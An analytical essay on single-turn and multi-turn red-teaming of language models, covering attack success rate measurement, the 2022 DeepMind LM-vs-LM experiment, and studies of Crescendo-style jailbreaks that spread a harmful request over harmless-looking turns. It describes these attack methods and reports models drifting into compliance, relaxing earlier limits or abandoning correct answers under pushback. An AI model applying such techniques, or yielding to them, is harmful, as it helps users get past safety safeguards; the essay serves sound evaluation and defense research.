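# Multi-turn and single-turn red-teaming of language models: what each detects, and whether the findings reduce harm

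## What single-turn and multi-turn tests are, and what "better" could mean

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, to find its faults before users meet them. The name comes from military exercises, and later from computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) keeps the older sense of methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and notes that with generative AI the word increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or simply incorrect answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a still broader definition in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which includes any structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. After surveying industry cases and the research literature, Feffer and Sinha (2024)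 concluded in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that it was still unclear what exactly the practice is and what part it could play in regulation.

Most people use language models in a chat, where the model receives the whole conversation so far each time it replies. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A single-turn test sends one message and judges the reply. A multi-turn test continues the conversation, so the model receives each later message along with the earlier turns.

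Suppose a library runs a chat assistant for readers of detective novels and has instructed it never to reveal the murderer. One tester sends a single message asking for the murderer's name in one novel. The assistant declines, and the single-turn test records no failure. Another tester takes four turns. She asks for a list of the characters, then for where each of them was on the night of the crime. The assistant answers both questions because the information is in the early chapters. Her third message asks how many of those alibis still hold at the end of the book, and the assistant replies that all but one do. Her fourth asks whose does not, and the assistant's answer identifies the murderer. None of her messages asked for the murderer's name directly, and the last would make no sense without the three before it.

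### The parts of a test

Every such test has a target model, an attacker, a judge and a budget. The target model is the one being tested. The attacker writes the messages, and the judge decides whether a reply is harmful. The budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker may use on one goal, which in the library example is the murderer's name. The attacker may be a person or, as in a 2022 experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues, another language model. Much of the research is about jailbreaks, which are messages or whole conversations that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

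Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, write the conversation down as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, r_t is the reply of the target model M, and H_{t−1} is the list of all earlier messages and replies. At the first turn the list is empty, and a single-turn test stops there. An attacker who goes on has more to decide than wording: whether to continue, to rephrase a message that the model refused, to go back to an earlier point, or to give up. The budget in *MT-JailBench* therefore has several limits, on turns, on retries, on total exchanges with the target and on the number of different strategies the attacker may try.

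These tests are slow when people act as both attacker and judge. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, averaging 16.4 turns. Two annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken a given safety rule. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Even in the small library example, annotators could disagree about whether the assistant spoiled the novel when it gave the name or one turn earlier, when it revealed that one alibi fails.

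Automated judges are cheaper, but they can disagree widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 50 harmful requests, giving 150 cases per attack. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases scored 96.0% of cases as successful, while a language model with written scoring instructions scored 2.7% as successful. The researchers read the 50 replies from one of the models themselves and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

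### What the success rate counts

Red-teaming exercises usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. The rate depends on whether an "attack" means a single reply, a conversation or a goal. Say the library tests ten novels, each as a separate goal, with five four-turn conversations per novel. That makes 50 conversations and 200 replies. Six replies give away an ending, and they fall in five conversations about three of the novels. The ASR can then be correctly reported as 3% of replies, 10% of conversations or 30% of goals.

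Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because the rates reflect the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the share of successful attempts as the typical meaning but notes that usage varies. Researchers also have no settled names for the variants. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the label "Top-1", which in one well-known evaluation means that at least one of several attacks worked on a goal, and in another paper means the score of the single best attack across all goals.

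Developers who run both kinds of test also report them in different units. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it has since replaced, Anthropic gives the share of single prompts that the model answered harmlessly and the share of multi-turn conversations in which it behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, without the standing instructions that Anthropic's own chat site adds, the figures were 99.90% of prompts and 84% of conversations (±6 points). The 160-fold difference in failure rates can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the tests differed in other ways. The single prompts came in seven languages, while in the conversations another Claude model played a user with a persona and tactics specified by Anthropic's policy experts, and the grading followed a rubric specific to the subject. A conversation also includes several replies in which the model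 can go wrong. With the chat site's instructions, the gap disappeared, at 99.98% of prompts and 100% of conversations.

### Four claims under one word

People who call multi-turn testing better may mean any of four things:

- that it finds more failures;
- that it finds different failures;
- that its findings lead to fixes that hold;
- that those fixes reduce harm in real use.

Each needs its own kind of evidence, and a test could do well on the first and badly on the last.

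The argument that multi-turn tests find more failures doesn't require an experiment. A single-turn test is a multi-turn test stopped after one turn. Suppose testers continue the conversations from any set of opening messages and count a conversation as a failure if any reply in it is harmful. The count still includes every failure from the first turn, plus any conversations that fail only later, so extra turns can't lower it.

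That is true if both tests use the same opening messages, the same number of conversations and the same judge, and if the scoring rule counts a harmful reply wherever it comes. These conditions are seldom all met. The library's patient tester never opened with the blunt question, so her conversation does not contain the single-turn test. If the assistant had been careless about blunt questions but wary of talk about alibis, only the single message would have caught it. A judge who reads just the last reply will miss a spoiler in the second. Each reply also costs money, so a tester who can afford 200 replies must choose between, say, 200 different opening messages and 50 conversations of four turns, and it is not obvious in advance which will find more failures. Published attacks differ on several of these points at once. Zhang and colleagues write that one method may get more turns, another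 may restart from many strategies, and a third may have a more permissive judge. When they controlled for budgets and judges, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially.

The number of tries deserves particular suspicion, because its effect is so much larger than intuition suggests. If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

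1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries. Over 90 tries, it succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, though it is no more likely to succeed on the ninetieth try than on the first. Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison in the literature with this problem. An earlier study had reported success on 89% of goals for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used 392 replies per request for its own method and one for the rival. With a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies produce at least one success 98% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so we can't tell from the gap between them which method is more effective.

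If any harmful reply counts as a failure, a model is more likely to fail a multi-turn test simply because it gives more replies. For example, a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, would fail 1% of single-turn tests and 3.9% of four-turn tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same quantity from the defender's side. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so a larger budget can lower its score but not raise it. The card's static test uses a fixed set of prompts and reports the share of individual attacks that the model refused. Comparing the two scores therefore means comparing a worst case over n attempts with an average over individual attacks.

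The formula suits fresh restarts of the same attack much better than the turns of one conversation, where each reply depends on the ones before and p may rise or fall. It also fails for averages. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on one request and never on another. The average is 1%, but 90 tries at each request will on average break about 42% of them, not the 60% the formula gives for 1%, because more tries don't help with the second request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows more generally that the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for a single request, while the average of that chance over requests of unequal difficulty can shrink far more slowly.

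The claim that multi-turn testing finds different failures depends less on these calculations. Multi-turn testing could be worthwhile even if it found no more failures than single-turn testing, as long as some of them could not occur in a single message. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, which can only happen over multiple turns. OpenAI tests for self-harm and violence with conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. One clear case is enough to show that such failures exist, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism any red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" and reports no rates. Finding out how common the failures are still requires measurement.

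Faults found by red-teaming still have to be fixed. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice inside organizations, divides the work into hypothesizing risks, designing a test strategy, running the tests, and proposing mitigations, which are changes to the model or the system around it. The study also describes how defense teams that know the risk categories in advance reinforce the system against those patterns, and red teamers then feel pushed towards something new and away from thorough testing of known weaknesses. A fix may therefore look sound because nobody has retested it. A better check is a held-out attack, of a kind the developers did not use in building the fix. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-6 Astra, taking half the prompts in each static test from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data.

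Neither the number of failures in a test nor the number of user complaints shows how many people were harmed in real use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent those in ordinary traffic, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that research on automated scoring does not establish that a score measures actual harm. Tests and complaints can also cover different subjects. Weidinger and colleagues sorted four collections of conversations by topic, including their own (STAR), two from earlier red-teaming efforts, and one of real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the conversations in an earlier Anthropic red-teaming collection and 0.4% of the flagged ones. Advice and recommendations made up about 1% of the STAR conversations and 30% of the flagged ones. These differences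 do not mean that red teams test the wrong subjects, since someone who wanted help with a crime and got it has no reason to complain.

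## The 2022 experiment in which one language model tested another in conversation

In February 2022, nine researchers at DeepMind published a method for using a language model as the attacker in red-teaming. Their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), begins with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. Developers could already pay people to look for such gaps by hand, but the expense limits the number and variety of questions people write, whereas a model can write hundreds of thousands.

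Most of the paper covers tests that use single messages. A shorter part covers whole conversations with the same chatbot and judge, which makes the paper an early example of using both kinds of test on one target.

The chatbot was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. Gopher is a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to continue text from the internet and other sources. Its developers turned it into a chatbot by putting a hand-written text before every conversation, which introduced a respectful, polite assistant and gave examples of its answers. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the red-teaming research, told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the chatbot would decline or complain when users tried slurs on it, but that they could trick it with a bit more effort. Developers have since trained their models to refuse,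 so the 2022 percentages below don't indicate how often a current chatbot gives offense.

### How the single-turn test worked

In this method, an attacker model writes many test messages, the target replies to each, and a classifier flags the replies that look harmful. The attacker and target were both Gopher, with different instructions. Irving's reason for using the same model was that the attacker would automatically have the same knowledge as its target.

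The DeepMind team used a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, to classify replies as offensive or not. They trained it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, which Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) created for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by paying people to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and to label each one. The classifier matched the collection's labels 84.5% of the time. It estimated the probability s that a reply was offensive, given the conversation so far, and a reply counted as a failure if s was at least 0.5.

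The researchers tried four ways of generating the questions. One was zero-shot generation, in which the model gets no examples to imitate. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, without requesting provocative ones, and kept any continuation that contained a question mark until they had 500,000 different questions.

Few-shot generation adds five of those questions to the list as examples. The researchers drew them at random, with weights proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the score of the question's reply and T is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore e^8 times, or about 3,000 times, as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1.

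For supervised learning, they retrained the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. Reinforcement learning started from this retrained attacker. It wrote new questions, and for each one it received a reward of

−log(1 − s)

A reply scored 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69 and a reply scored 0.99 gets 4.6, so the attacker gains most from replies that the classifier scores close to 1. An attacker trained on this reward alone can end up repeating one question that works. To prevent that, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from how the attacker worded its questions before this training. They weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

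### What single messages found

The classifier marked 18,444 of the 500,000 replies to zero-shot questions as offensive, or 3.7%. The other attackers learned from those failures and drew offensive replies more often, but their questions were more alike. The last column of the table scores how much of a question's wording recurs in the other questions.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Repetition score |
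|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies 42.3% of the time, more than eleven times the rate for zero-shot questions. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to answer badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had pushed the attacker to ask this repeatedly. A large part of the 42.3% is probably this one fault counted many times. A tester who wanted to find different faults would do better with the zero-shot questions, despite their lower success rate.

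For the last row, the researchers gave Gopher the human-written opening questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. The reinforcement-learning attacker with the strongest penalty roughly matched these questions on both success and variety, but people relied far more than the attacker on questions that were themselves offensive. The researchers also listed the 100 noun phrases that most often marked an offensive reply from Gopher, and 37 of them do not appear in the human collection. They took this as evidence that automated and manual testing find different failures. I would expect some of those gaps anyway, since the human collection has only about 79,000 messages and involved other chatbots.

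The researchers could test for other faults by changing the attacker's instruction. They had it write 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. Some of the numbers were real, including those of a suicide helpline and a hospital that the chatbot gave as its own. Of the replies to the original half-million questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words of Gopher's training data. Each of these failures was a reply to a single message.

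### From questions to conversations

For the conversations, the researchers let the two models take turns writing. The target replied as in any multi-turn test. The attacker A also received H_{t−1}, the list of all earlier messages and replies, and wrote its next message from it:

q_t ~ A(· | H_{t−1})

The sign ~ means the message is a random draw from what the attacker might write. The list includes the target's last reply, so the attacker can adapt to that reply.

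Conversations could last up to eight turns, or 16 messages. A quarter ended sooner because the attacker produced the blank line that marks the end of a dialogue.

The researchers compared three adversarial methods. In the zero-shot method, the attacker wrote the lines of a user whom a short introduction described as trying to provoke the chatbot into rude or toxic remarks, subtly and without being too toxic in return. The conditional zero-shot method used the same introduction but took its opening message from the 500,000 questions of the single-turn test. The few-shot method added two example conversations, drawn at random from 85 in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection that had at least seven offensive chatbot replies. Conversations in that collection had 14 messages, seven of them from the chatbot, so every chatbot reply in these examples was offensive.

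As a control, the researchers also had Gopher write both sides of conversations with no adversary, using the text that introduced the polite assistant. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of the four methods, and the classifier scored every chatbot reply.

### Offensive replies became more frequent

In all three adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Perez's doctoral thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), includes the study and reprints the chart of these results. The chart's scale stops short of 20%, so even at the worst turn the classifier labelled more than 80% of replies inoffensive. Perez and colleagues claim the rise only for the adversarial methods, which suggests that conversation length alone did not cause it.

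"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" concluded that adversarial conversations expose harmful behavior that does not occur in the first turn, and that finding it requires a multi-turn test. In one example of this, the attacker, playing the user, writes that it is very angry at someone. The chatbot asks how angry, then offers to help with an angry email and suggests, without being asked, that the user might want to include swear words. By the end it agrees to make the recipient feel stupid. Several of its later replies are just "OK" or "No problem!", which are harmful only because of what they agree to. In another example, the classifier marked most of the chatbot's replies as offensive and none of the attacker's messages.

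These examples show that some conversations start well and go bad. The rising average is harder to interpret, partly because some conversations ended early and the researchers do not report which. Suppose that in 10 of 100 conversations every reply is offensive, and in the other 90 none is. The share of offensive replies at the first turn is 10%. If 25 of the inoffensive conversations end before the eighth turn, the share there rises to 10 out of 75, or 13.3%, although no conversation has got worse. Losing a quarter of the conversations in this way can't raise the share by more than a third, so it could explain a small rise but not a doubling.

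The attacker's instructions may also have contributed. In the conditional version, the model that wrote the opening question had no instruction to provoke, but the model that wrote the later messages did. The second message may have drawn more offensive replies simply because it was more provocative. The researchers do not report testing this by sending the later messages without the earlier conversation and measuring how often the replies were still offensive.

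### One offensive reply predicted another

The researchers then measured how often a reply was offensive when the previous n replies had all been offensive, for n from one to seven. The more offensive replies had come before, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. This held for all four methods, including the control. Perez and colleagues write that offensive replies "beget" offensive replies, and advise stopping such conversations as soon as possible.

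"Beget" implies that one reply causes the next. That may well be true, since Gopher was trained to continue text and a rude exchange is likely to stay rude. But the same pattern would appear if replies had no effect on each other and some conversations were worse from the start, for example because they opened on a touchier subject or the attacker happened to take a nastier tone.

Suppose each conversation has its own fixed chance p of an offensive reply, the same at every turn. The chance of an offensive reply after n offensive ones is then

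E[p^(n+1)] / E[p^n]

where E is the average over all conversations. If p differs between conversations, this number goes up with n. Say that p is 2% in nine conversations out of ten and 60% in the tenth. The chance that the first reply is offensive is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%. After one offensive reply, the chance of another is 47%, and after two it is 59%. Nothing has changed within any conversation. Each offensive reply just makes it more likely that the conversation is one of the bad ones.

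In this example, the share of offensive replies stays at 7.8% from the first turn to the last. Differences between conversations can therefore explain why offensive replies cluster, but not, by themselves, why they became more frequent. Of 4,000 conversations in the example, only about 11 would begin with seven offensive replies in a row, so there would be little data on runs that long.

To test whether one offensive reply leads to others, the researchers could have continued two copies of a conversation, one with an offensive reply and one with a polite reply in its place, but the published experiment does not include this comparison. Fewer offensive replies in the second copy would have meant that the original reply contributed to the later ones, either directly or by changing what the attacker wrote next.

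The advice to stop early holds whether an offensive reply causes the later ones or is only a sign of a bad conversation, because ending the conversation prevents them either way. The cause matters for a milder remedy, such as deleting the offensive reply and letting the conversation continue. Deletion would help if the reply itself was causing the later ones, but would do little if the subject or the user was.

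### What the researchers left untested

The study was not designed to compare how many offensive replies single-turn and conversational tests find, and its results can't show which finds more. The zero-shot single-turn test collected 500,000 replies, of which 18,444 were offensive. Each conversational method collected at most 32,000 replies, from 4,000 conversations of up to eight turns. Even if one reply in five had been offensive at every turn, which is more than the chart allows, a conversational method would have found only 6,400, so the difference in totals comes from the number of replies. A fair comparison would use the same number of replies and equally strong attackers. The strongest single-turn attacker had a rate of 42.3%, higher than any conversational method reached at any turn, but it was trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers never trained a conversational attacker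 that way.

The paper also reports no human check of the conversation results. Irving described the classifier to Filan as a filter. A team can set it to flag too much and have people review the results, so false alarms are tolerable as long as it misses few failures. That works for finding failures, but a percentage calculated from unreviewed flags includes the false alarms.

The researchers found one bias in the classifier. It marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training data, a person always spoke first, so the odd-numbered messages were the human ones. These were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to use a message's position to judge it. When the researchers put a "Hello" before each question, making it the second message, the share marked offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. The chatbot's replies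 are always even-numbered, so this bias can't explain why they became more offensive over a conversation. But a classifier that learned to distinguish odd from even positions may also have learned to distinguish early from late ones, and human readers could have checked whether it had.

Perez and colleagues say that the method is not an exhaustive search, which matters because an outside attacker needs only one success. A language model inherits biases from its training data and will write fewer questions about some groups and topics than others. If no question draws a harmful reply, they treat that as evidence of low risk for the kind of questions tested. A classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation, so a team can miss a whole class of harm it did not think to look for.

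In a summary for DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues suggest four ways to repair the chatbot: blocking phrases that often occur in harmful replies, removing offensive text from the training data, adding an example of good behavior to the chatbot's introduction, and training the model to make its original harmful reply less likely. One candidate for removal is a joke about dyslexic people, which the chatbot repeated and which occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. The researchers did not rerun the tests with any of these repairs in place. Irving told Filan that failures had not been hard to find, and he left to later work the question of how well the method would do after several rounds of finding and fixing them.

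## How a conversation can bring out harm that its first message does not

In the 2022 experiment, offensive replies became more frequent as the adversarial conversations went on, but the experiment couldn't show why. Researchers have since suggested several reasons. A user may spread a harmful request over messages that each look harmless. The model may treat its own earlier replies as a precedent. Its safety training may have covered mostly single messages, or it may become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. More than one of these can be true, but they predict different results when a researcher removes or changes part of a conversation.

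### Harmful intent spread over several messages

The patient tester in the library example asked only about characters and alibis, as any reader might. If multi-turn attacks work through such innocent wording, the model should refuse the same request when it is made directly in one message. The model should also respond in much the same way whether it receives the innocently worded material as a conversation or as one long message.

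Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested both predictions in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, a published attack that starts with innocuous questions and then refers back to the model's replies to move gradually towards a request the model would normally refuse. One of their conversations begins with a question about the history of a war. They studied five successful attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and on a version of it with extra protection. Both models refused the same requests when the researchers made them directly.

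Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked at what changed inside the models. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from these numbers whether a token belonged to a harmful or a harmless reply. They trained it only on replies to single messages, and it was right more than 99% of the time on new examples of that kind.

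They next took the final, harmful reply of each attack and kept its wording fixed while varying how much of the conversation came before it. With p for the user's messages and r for the model's replies, the model received the last k turns of an n-turn conversation:

p_{n−k+1}, r_{n−k+1}, …, p_n, r_n

For each k, the researchers measured the share of tokens in the reply r_n that the classifier labeled harmful. The share tended to fall as k increased, usually most sharply between one turn and two, and rose again when they replaced the conversation with the direct request. The reply was the same throughout, so the difference came from the text before it. *GRAF* (2025) describes a similar but slight effect, in which added dialogue history moved the representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

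The second prediction also held. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole history into one user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked, so these attacks did not need to be split into turns. A single-turn test could have included the long message, but somebody would first have had to write the model's replies, and the easiest way to get those is to have the conversation. For these five attacks, conversing was mainly a way to find a context in which the model would comply.

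Five conversations with one small model are too few to show how often spreading a request over several messages makes it succeed. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single messages and conversations on a much larger scale. Its dataset has 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Language models wrote the scripts, and the researchers repeatedly retrained these models on the scripts that worked. The user's messages are all fixed in advance, so they don't change in response to the target model's replies.

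A separate attack generator wrote single messages for the same goals as a comparison. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

That comparison favors the conversations. During the retraining rounds, a script generally entered the collection only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the tested combinations of target model and judge. Song and colleagues describe no such selection for the single messages. Picking out the categories where single messages did worst exaggerates the gap further, since some of those categories will have scored low by chance.

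A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. The researchers took 50 new harmful requests from another collection and had their attack models turn each into conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when each was tried once.

| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
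| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations did better than single messages on all three models, but by much less than in the main comparison, and on Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. The numbers are also small, since 8% of 50 requests is only four. Some of the gain may come from wording, because the single messages were taken unchanged from the original collection, while models trained to attack wrote the conversations. I would take the table as modest evidence that spreading a request over several turns helps, but it doesn't show that more turns always help more.

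### When in the conversation attacks succeed

If an attack works by building up context, it should succeed in later turns. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used *MUSE*, a safety-testing platform, to record the turn at which each attack first succeeded. They ran several attack strategies on six models, with 200 harmful goals and a limit of ten turns. A judge model labeled each reply as full compliance, partial compliance or some form of refusal, and a run ended at the first full compliance.

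Direct single requests obtained full compliance 3.1% of the time. Crescendo obtained it in 28.5% of runs, and Violent Durian, a strategy that applies pressure from the first message by claiming authority or urgency, in 27.5%. Violent Durian had 39% of its successes in the first three turns, while Crescendo's successes accumulated steadily up to turn ten. Successful Crescendo runs took 5.8 to 7.0 turns on average, depending on the model, compared with 3.8 to 4.8 for Violent Durian.

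Wang and colleagues compare the 39% of Violent Durian's successes that came in the first three turns with the 30% expected if successes were spread evenly over all ten. But a run stops when it succeeds, so fewer runs are left for the later turns, and even a constant chance of success per turn would put more than 30% of successes in the first three. On the model most vulnerable to Violent Durian, 72% of runs succeeded. A constant chance of 12% per turn would produce that total, with 44% of the successes in the first three turns. The same calculation for all six models together gives about 38%, almost exactly the observed figure. Violent Durian's early successes are therefore roughly what a constant chance per turn would produce, with no help from the earlier conversation.

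Crescendo's successes come later than they would if every turn had the same chance of success, in which case the average successful turn would be below 5.5. But its early messages are designed to contain no harmful request, so they could hardly succeed against any model. The timing therefore partly reflects the attacker's plan and does not by itself show that the model's resistance weakened.

The most successful strategy in MUSE was PAIR, which does not use a conversation. It rewrites a single message up to ten times and sends each version without the earlier ones. PAIR obtained full compliance in 74.8% of runs, but the judge may have put the conversational strategies at a disadvantage. The judge evaluated each reply using the harmful goal but not the earlier turns, so it could miss harm that a user would get by combining several replies, as we would expect when an attacker spreads a request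 over several turns.

### The model's own replies as a precedent

A model that has started moving towards a harmful answer may go further because the next step is consistent with what it has already written. If so, hiding its earlier replies from it should weaken the attack. If it matters that the model wrote those replies, attributing the same text to the user should also weaken the attack.

The pasted-message experiment tested whether authorship matters by removing the markers that show which parts of the conversation the model wrote, and removing them made almost no difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues also hid the content of the earlier replies from the model while it processed the final one. In some attacks, this increased the share of tokens classified as harmful, which suggests that the earlier replies had been making the final one look more innocent. In others the share barely changed,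 and the researchers suspect that the user's messages mattered more there. So earlier replies can contribute, but apparently as part of the text and not because the model recognizes them as its own.

A Google DeepMind study supports this with a different method. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They gave it yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and trained a classifier to tell true from false answers by the model's internal representations. For a set of questions, they then calculated

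margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the classifier's score for an answer, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. A positive margin means that the model represents the true answers as more factual than the false ones. A negative margin means the reverse.

The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a chatbot talks about being conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general facts. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect.

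A transcript in which the assistant makes a claim is therefore enough, even if the model didn't write it. But a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the change. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role cued by the conversation. They also had it process a scripted debate between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, and its representations swung back and forth with the argument. If each turn simply wore down the model's resistance, the representations would have moved in one direction.

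### Safety training on single messages

A model that learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from single messages may not refuse them in a multi-turn conversation. If so, a defense built from single messages should stop single-message attacks but not multi-turn ones.

The protected version of Llama is a good test because its developers trained it with "circuit breakers", a method that pushes the model's representation of harmful content so far from normal that the model can't keep writing it. The model's answer to one direct request broke down into nonsense. The developers reported that the method reduced the success rate of various unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten goals, allowing up to ten turns and ten retreats to an earlier point. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected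 model and 64.2% of the time against the original.

The 3.8% and 54.2% success rates are not directly comparable, because the attacks, goals and budgets all differed. The fall from 64.2% to 54.2% is a fairer measure, since the researchers attacked both models in the same way, but it is small. The effect also varied by goal, with the protection reducing the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one, while the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. The automated judge's ratings did not always match the researchers' idea of success, so the researchers carried out the five attacks for their close study by hand.

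The classifier results are harder to interpret because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single messages. They acknowledge that it may have responded to some difference other than harmfulness when they applied it to conversations. This is a serious worry because the Gemma experiments show that a classifier fitted outside a conversation can give reversed results inside one. But if the classifier did fail in this way, it is an example of a safety tool that works on single messages and misclassifies conversations.

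This evidence does not prove that single-message training causes the weakness, because multi-turn attacks might be harder to resist however a model was trained. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same harms, one with single messages and the other with conversations, and then attack both.

### Loss of reliability as the conversation grows

If a conversation's length alone makes a model unreliable, its answers should get worse even when nobody is trying to mislead it and the added turns contain nothing new. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* by asking ordinary multiple-choice questions and following each with the same short message nine times. The table shows accuracy on math problems at the first turn and at the later turn where it was lowest.

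| Follow-up message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Results for other models varied widely. When the researchers combined "You are wrong" with a reworded version of the question, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on the math problems, while GPT-4o fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on a set of general-knowledge questions. All of these models are now old.

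As a control, the researchers repeated 500 of the math questions to Gemini nine times without challenging its answers. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. These conversations were also ten turns long, so the model gave up correct answers mainly because the user kept questioning them, not because of the conversation's length.

He and colleagues describe the process with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let a_t be the share of answers that are correct at turn t, d the chance that the model drops a correct answer, and c the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then

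a_{t+1} = (1 − d) a_t + c (1 − a_t)

and over many turns accuracy approaches c / (c + d). If a model drops 10% of its correct answers at each turn and corrects 5% of its wrong ones, accuracy will approach one third, whether it started at 90% or at 10%. This explains an otherwise odd result. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and improved by roughly two points under the same challenges. The follow-ups made the model switch answers, and a model that is nearly always wrong has little to lose by switching.

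The researchers did not test refusals, but the calculation suggests why persistence might work on them. Each challenge gives the model another chance to drop a correct refusal. In a quiz, the model may later return to the right answer, but returning to a refusal after a harmful reply helps much less because the user has already read the reply.

### Harm without an attacker

The same weaknesses can affect people who are not trying to get around a model's safeguards. Someone who is becoming delusional, or increasingly dependent on a chatbot, may talk to it for weeks. A single-message test can show whether the model detects an obvious crisis, but not whether it detects or encourages a gradual change. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

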